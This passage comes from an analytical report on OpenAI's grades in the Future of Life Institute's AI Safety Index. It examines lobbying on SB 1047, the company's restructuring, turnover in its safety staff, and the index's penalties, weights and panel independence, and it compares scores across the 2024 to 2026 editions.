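The sheet also covers military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies without announcing the change, and it was working with the US Defense Department on cybersecurity tools. Military work can't explain much of the gap with Anthropic, which had partnered with the data company Palantir to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Google sold AI services to armed forces, and Meta had opened its models to defence contractors. The panel's published comments on governance don't mention military work.

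### Transparency and communication (D-)

OpenAI did worst in the domain called "Transparency", a misleading name because three of its five indicators concern lobbying, testimony to lawmakers and what a company's leaders say about catastrophic risk. Under FLI's definitions, a company earns an A if it actively advocates safety regulation and often warns of catastrophe, and an F if it tries to block regulation and disparages such concerns. Grades A, B and C also require some level of transparency, which is not part of the definitions of D and F.

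OpenAI doesn't fit the definition of a D well, which is for a company that "does not acknowledge catastrophic risks". Altman had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, told Congress in May 2023 that things could go "quite wrong", and described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". FLI noted that his more recent posts focused on benefits, but the panel still gave OpenAI credit for speaking publicly about extreme risks. A C seems closer, since it describes a company that has acknowledged the danger and is moderately transparent, but whose lobbyists typically oppose regulation. OpenAI's score of 0.88 also includes the deduction for declining FLI's survey.

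The panel complained mainly about lobbying. OpenAI had lobbied European institutions not to classify ChatGPT as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, a category that carries stricter duties. It also opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In a letter of 21 August 2024 to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely, but argued that the federal government should regulate them. It wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states competing for the few available experts would spread them too thinly. OpenAI also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. It listed three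 federal bills it supported, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, and suggested that states limit themselves to issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This is nearly right. OpenAI's letter mentions the safety protocols that developers would have to write and the state bodies that would enforce them. But OpenAI objects only to the state being in charge, and never argues that the protocols would be harmful or unworkable. It already had a similar document, its Preparedness Framework.

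The argument for federal regulation is reasonable, since a model released in California is available everywhere, but Congress had passed no comparable law. The three bills in the letter dealt with research, education and the AI Safety Institute, and none of them, as OpenAI described them, would have put safety duties on the company. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to Wiener that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that the plan in 2022 had been for companies to make voluntary commitments on dangerous abilities, which would then serve as a template for legislation.

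FLI's sheet contains a better measure of openness, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The May 2024 edition scored developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The table lists the Stanford totals alongside the panel's scores and each company's position on SB 1047.

| Company | Panel's transparency score | Stanford total (out of 100) | Position on SB 1047 |
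|---|---|---|---|
| x.AI | 2.23 | No score | Musk supported it |
| Zhipu AI | 2.17 | No score | None recorded |
| Anthropic | 1.63 | 51 | Sought changes, then cautious support |
| Google DeepMind | 1.13 | 47 | Opposed |
| OpenAI | 0.88 | 49 | Opposed |
| Meta | 0.00 | 60 | Opposed |

Meta has the highest Stanford score and got a zero from the panel. OpenAI was two points behind Anthropic and two ahead of Google DeepMind, which is practically a tie. The panel's scores match the last column much better. The three companies that opposed the bill are at the bottom, and x.AI, whose owner supported it, is at the top even though it had published no safety evaluations. OpenAI's system card for o1-preview had about 30 pages of them. (x.AI and Zhipu AI had also answered FLI's survey, which spared them the deduction.)

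Stanford's index is a limited check because it covers data, labour and computing power as well as safety, and because it scored GPT-4, which was more than a year old by then. OpenAI did not do well on it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's total had risen by only one point since October 2023, and the average developer scored 58. The D- is best read as a grade for OpenAI's politics, including a penalty. On disclosure alone, OpenAI was mediocre and about level with the two companies that beat it overall.

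### What happened next

The restructuring went better than the panel had reason to fear. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025 and completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public-benefit corporation and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors, while Altman received no stake. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit and can stop a release.

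These terms weaken the panel's concern about control. Its concern about profit is better supported, because OpenAI abolished the cap on returns. The two boards also had nearly the same members when the deal closed, so the nonprofit's oversight depended on directors checking decisions they had helped make.

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel had raised OpenAI's governance grade to a C. It now graded the domain on only four indicators, company structure and three aspects of whistleblowing, so part of the rise may come from the new criteria. New criteria may also explain part of OpenAI's rise from a D- to a B- in transparency, which FLI had renamed "information sharing". Only one of that domain's ten indicators was about policy on regulation. On lobbying, the panel still wanted OpenAI to bring its policy positions into line with its stated safety commitments.

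FLI stopped collecting evidence for that edition on 3 June, just before another round of changes to OpenAI's safety teams. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that OpenAI was putting safety and research under a single vice-president. This could give safety staff more influence over how models are built. It also makes one person responsible for both safety and progress on capabilities, which is the conflict of interest that worried the panel in 2024. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) describes a series of departures as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

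According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. If the newspaper was right, the disbanding would support the panel's judgment more strongly than the end of Superalignment did, since OpenAI's own release rules depend on the Preparedness team's tests. While the report remains disputed, it shouldn't count for much either way.

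David Robinson, who led the team that writes OpenAI's system cards and was the main author of the 2025 Preparedness Framework, had left by early October. Citing Business Insider, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (2026) that he had given no public reason and that OpenAI had named no successor. It also reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for leaking. Robinson's exit adds to the turnover that the panel complained about, but without a stated reason it isn't evidence of a dispute over safety. Companies commonly dismiss people for leaking, and the report doesn't establish that the leaks were warnings about risk, so the firings don't show a return to the old exit agreements.

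## OpenAI's response and the objections to the method

OpenAI refused to cooperate with FLI's survey for the 2024 index, and it didn't respond when Time asked for comment on the grades. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and x.AI didn't respond to Time either, so OpenAI's silence towards the magazine means little.

OpenAI described its safety practices in a February 2025 update, published before an AI summit in Paris. The update reports on promises OpenAI had made at earlier summits. It doesn't mention the index, but it covers much of the same ground. OpenAI describes a standing network of outside experts who probe its models for weaknesses. It had also tested its models in public jailbreak arenas to make them more resistant, and it reports that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes had evaluated o1-preview and o1. It lists penetration tests of its systems, safeguards against insider threats,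 and four reports from 2024 on misuse of its models that it had caught, including by an Iranian influence operation.

OpenAI's response left out most of what had hurt its grades. It didn't discuss the computing power OpenAI had promised to the Superalignment team, the departures, the exit agreements or the company's opposition to SB 1047, and it gave no plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's case is strongest on testing, where the panel had already given it a C.

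A year after the D+, OpenAI commented on a later edition of the index. NBC News Clone's *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*, a rewritten copy of an NBC article, quotes a spokesperson: "Safety is core to how we build and deploy AI". The rest of the statement covers research, safeguards, testing and publication in equally general terms. The statement is stock text, since the same sentences appear under OpenAI's name in Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*, on a European Union website about children's online safety. OpenAI didn't dispute FLI's method in either document, so the objections below mostly come from FLI's own report.

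### The survey penalty

The Future of Life Institute gives two different sizes for the penalty it imposed on companies that ignored its survey. In the main text of the 2024 index, the penalty is "one grade step", or about 0.3 points. In the grading sheet, the institute told the panel it would deduct "one grade point", or 1.0.

OpenAI's overall grade would still be a D+ without the penalty, whether the penalty was 0.3 or 1.0. Removing a 0.3 penalty raises its transparency score from 0.88 to 1.18 and its overall score from 1.32 to 1.37, while removing a 1.0 penalty raises them to 1.88 and 1.49. The penalty's size matters more for the transparency grade. If FLI deducted a full point, the panel had originally given OpenAI a C-, which is closer to the written definitions than the published D-.

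It is also unclear which companies were penalized. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't answer the questions but referred FLI to public documents. According to the main text, the penalty applied to companies that "chose not to engage", which could include those three. The grading sheet limits it to companies that "refused to send back" the survey, which may mean only OpenAI. If all four were penalized, the penalty had little effect on OpenAI's position. If only OpenAI was penalized, and by a full point, the penalty accounts for 0.17 of the 0.23 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

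FLI defends the penalty as a way to encourage companies to take part and to recognise the value of openness. It also told panellists to ignore participation when grading, so that nobody would count it twice. But the penalty depended only on whether a company returned the form, so a company could escape it with very thin answers. When asked whether any internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models, x.AI wrote "Not E's style", presumably meaning Elon Musk. When asked about an internal audit team, its safety adviser replied that he went to "various random meetings to see what's happening". Zhipu AI answered several questions with "Not convenient to disclose". The panel could still mark a company down for its answers, and it gave x.AI an F for governance.

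### Equal weights

FLI offers no argument for giving every domain the same weight. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe might count safety frameworks and existential safety for more, while someone who cares about today's products might emphasise current harms. These are the results of some alternatives:

| Calculation | OpenAI's score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.32 | D+ |
| Each domain weighted by its number of indicators | 1.37 | D+ |
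| Without governance and transparency | 1.40 | D+ |
| Without governance, transparency and existential safety | 1.56 | D+ |
| Without current harms | 1.25 | D |
| Without risk assessment | 1.16 | D |

The third and fourth rows are most relevant to the complaint that the panel punished OpenAI for its boardroom crisis and its politics. Leaving out governance and transparency raises the score by only 0.08. Leaving out existential safety as well removes every domain in which FLI listed the departures, and OpenAI still gets a D+.

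Changing the domain weights can't easily raise OpenAI's grade to a C- because risk assessment is the only domain where it scored above a D+. That domain would need 57% of the total weight, with the other five sharing the rest equally, to bring the overall score up to 1.7. Lowering the grade is much easier. Doubling the weights of safety frameworks and existential safety, where OpenAI scored about 0.9, would lower its overall score to 1.22, a D.

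### The panel's judgement

The lack of published individual grades is a more serious problem. If four people graded existential safety, OpenAI's 0.93 could come from three Ds and a D-, or from a C, a C- and two Fs. The panel would have agreed that OpenAI's strategy was weak in the first case, but been evenly split between decent and useless in the second. FLI has kept individual grades confidential in later editions too. That may help panellists to be frank, but FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

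The Future of Life Institute quotes its president, Max Tegmark, defending the panel on the grounds that its reviewers have "decades of combined experience in AI and risk assessment". Their experience is a good reason to take their comments seriously, but it doesn't show that they would agree with each other, or that seven different experts would have given the same grades. Without a measure of how much the reviewers disagreed, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's 0.02-point margin above a D is meaningful. The ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades, because a reviewer who grades harshly is likely to do so for every company.

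The top grade is also out of reach. An A in existential safety requires "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and an A for a safety framework requires a rigorous guarantee that risks stay acceptable. Stuart Russell, a panellist, said in a statement quoted by Time that no current work provides a quantitative guarantee of safety, "nor does it seem possible" with today's approach to AI. So at least one grader thought no company could get an A in existential safety without changing how it built its models.

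A strict standard isn't necessarily wrong. Engineers in other fields have to show that a dangerous system is safe before anyone uses it, and they get no partial credit for good intentions. John McDermid, who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, found the low scores unsurprising, according to the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024). The definition of an A also had little effect on OpenAI's grades, which depended on where panellists set the boundaries of a D and a C. Existential safety is the exception because that domain had a stricter definition of a C, but leaving it out alone raises OpenAI's score only to 1.40.

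### FLI's independence

Some of FLI's campaigns have opposed work that OpenAI does. In 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures. Bengio and Russell, two of the 2024 panellists, signed it. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later fell out with it and now runs a competitor, also signed. In 2015 he gave FLI $10 million for research grants.

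Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) mentions that FLI has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk. The reporter on the NBC story disclosed that the centre funding their fellowship had received money from FLI, though the centre had no say in the reporting.

FLI has also used support for its own campaigns as evidence in its grading. The 2024 grading sheet lists Musk's signature on its pause letter under x.AI's communication about catastrophic risk. By July 2026, one of the index's 37 indicators was whether a company had answered FLI's survey, and another was whether its leaders had endorsed a 2025 FLI-organised statement against building superintelligence. A company can have good reasons not to sign such a statement, and refusing doesn't make its models more dangerous.

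A similar overlap favoured OpenAI. David Krueger, another panellist, initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the 2024 sheet lists the company leaders who signed it, including Altman.

Sneha Revanur's position is the most awkward. About two weeks after the index came out, her organisation, Encode, asked a federal court for permission to file a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. This doesn't prove that she graded unfairly, since any low grades she gave OpenAI may have reflected the same concerns that led her to oppose the conversion. But FLI's preference for academics and nonprofit leaders only limits conflicts of interest from ties to industry, not from ties to groups campaigning against a company.

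One hostile panellist couldn't have produced the D+, however. If a panellist had marked OpenAI a full point too low in all six domains, and each domain had only four graders, the minimum, correcting for this would raise OpenAI's overall score by 0.25, to 1.57, which is still a D+. If every panellist was 0.4 points too severe, slightly more than one grade step, OpenAI should have had a C-. But panellists who think AI companies in general are reckless would presumably have marked down OpenAI's rivals as well, so their severity would not explain why OpenAI came third.

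The grades don't suggest that FLI favored Musk, since his company, x.AI, got a D- overall and an F in four of the six domains. FLI also published its evidence, much of it from OpenAI's own documents, so anyone who suspects bias can check it. Readers can see the mismatch between GPT-4o and o1-preview in that evidence.

### Published evidence and actual practice

FLI could only give the panel what companies had published or chose to tell it, and what journalists had uncovered. A company that does careful work in private therefore risks a worse grade than one that writes at length about mediocre work.

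This probably helped OpenAI in risk assessment, since it published far more about its tests than x.AI, Meta or Zhipu AI, but it may have hurt OpenAI on security. FLI's survey began with a page of questions about how companies protect their systems, including penetration tests, background checks and physical access to offices. Yet none of the 42 indicators directly measured a company's own security. FLI used only indicators with conclusive evidence, and it probably had little on security because four of the six companies did not answer its questions. OpenAI's refusal to take part may therefore have helped to exclude an area in which it claims to be strong.

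The 2024 index also had no separate indicator for OpenAI's reports on misuse. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed these reports among the company's strengths.

The reply to this objection is that outsiders can't give credit for work they can't check. In its July 2025 survey, for example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether companies had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. OpenAI said it had an internal plan and linked to a public page about its general approach. The internal plan might be excellent, but the panel couldn't grade it, and neither lawmakers nor the public can rely on it.

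Other ratings offer only a limited check on FLI's. FLI names AI Lab Watch and the risk management ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI as the most comprehensive related projects. Both also judge companies from outside, so even if they ranked OpenAI exactly as FLI did, all three ratings could be based on credit for the same published documents.

Testing the models is a better check on part of FLI's index. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that does this. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks. It also checks that models still answer harmless requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything, as it could on one of the benchmarks FLI used in 2024. But such tests can't show whether a company would delay a profitable release or listen to a whistleblower. For those questions, FLI's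 approach of collecting documents and asking experts has no obvious replacement.

### OpenAI's grades in later editions

OpenAI's score rose to 2.10, a C, in July 2025 and to 2.31, a C+, that December. It fell to 2.28, a C, in July 2026. The December 2025 figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), with the number of indicators in brackets.

| Domain | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
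|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C (6) | B (6) | C+ (6) |
| Current harms | D+ (9) | C- (7) | C (9) |
| Safety frameworks | D- (8) | C+ (4) | C+ (4) |
| Existential safety | D- (4) | D (4) | D+ (4) |
| Governance | D+ (10) | C+ (4) | C (4) |
| Transparency, later information sharing | D- (5) | B (10) | B- (10) |
| **Overall** | **D+ (42)** | **C+ (35)** | **C (37)** |

OpenAI made real changes in 2025, such as adopting a more detailed Preparedness Framework and deciding to keep the nonprofit in control, but FLI changed the index at the same time, so OpenAI's higher score may not reflect improvement alone. Information sharing accounts for about a third of the rise between 2024 and July 2026, assuming that FLI still weights the six domains equally. It is also the domain that FLI altered most, shifting the emphasis from lobbying and public statements to matters such as whether companies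 publish the instructions they give their models and report serious incidents.

OpenAI also started answering the survey in July 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists it among the five companies that took part that December. Answering removed the penalty for refusing and gave FLI more information about the company.

By July 2026, Bengio, Jessica Newman and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had left the panel. Russell, Krueger, Revanur and Tegan Maharaj remained, and the panel also included Robert Trager of Oxford, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing.

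The two most recent editions are easier to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added only two, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, enough to turn a C+ into a C. So almost all of OpenAI's rise came while FLI was rebuilding the index, and it stopped once the indicators stayed mostly the same. This doesn't prove that the new method caused the rise, since OpenAI published its new framework in the same period.

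The other companies' scores provide another test. If FLI had simply become more generous, everyone should have gained by a similar amount.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.28 | +0.96 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.32 | +0.67 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.66 | +0.53 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.01 | +0.46 |
| x.AI | 0.75 | 0.65 | -0.10 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.88 | -0.23 |

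OpenAI gained the most, overtook Google DeepMind and halved the gap between its score and Anthropic's. Those two companies also switched from referring FLI to public documents to answering its survey, so participation alone doesn't explain why OpenAI gained 0.4 to 0.5 points more than they did. The end of the penalty could explain up to 0.17 points, if OpenAI was the only one of the three penalized in 2024. That leaves roughly 0.3 points, which could reflect safer practices or indicators that suit OpenAI better. FLI could find out which by asking its current panel to grade the 2024 evidence against the 2026 criteria.
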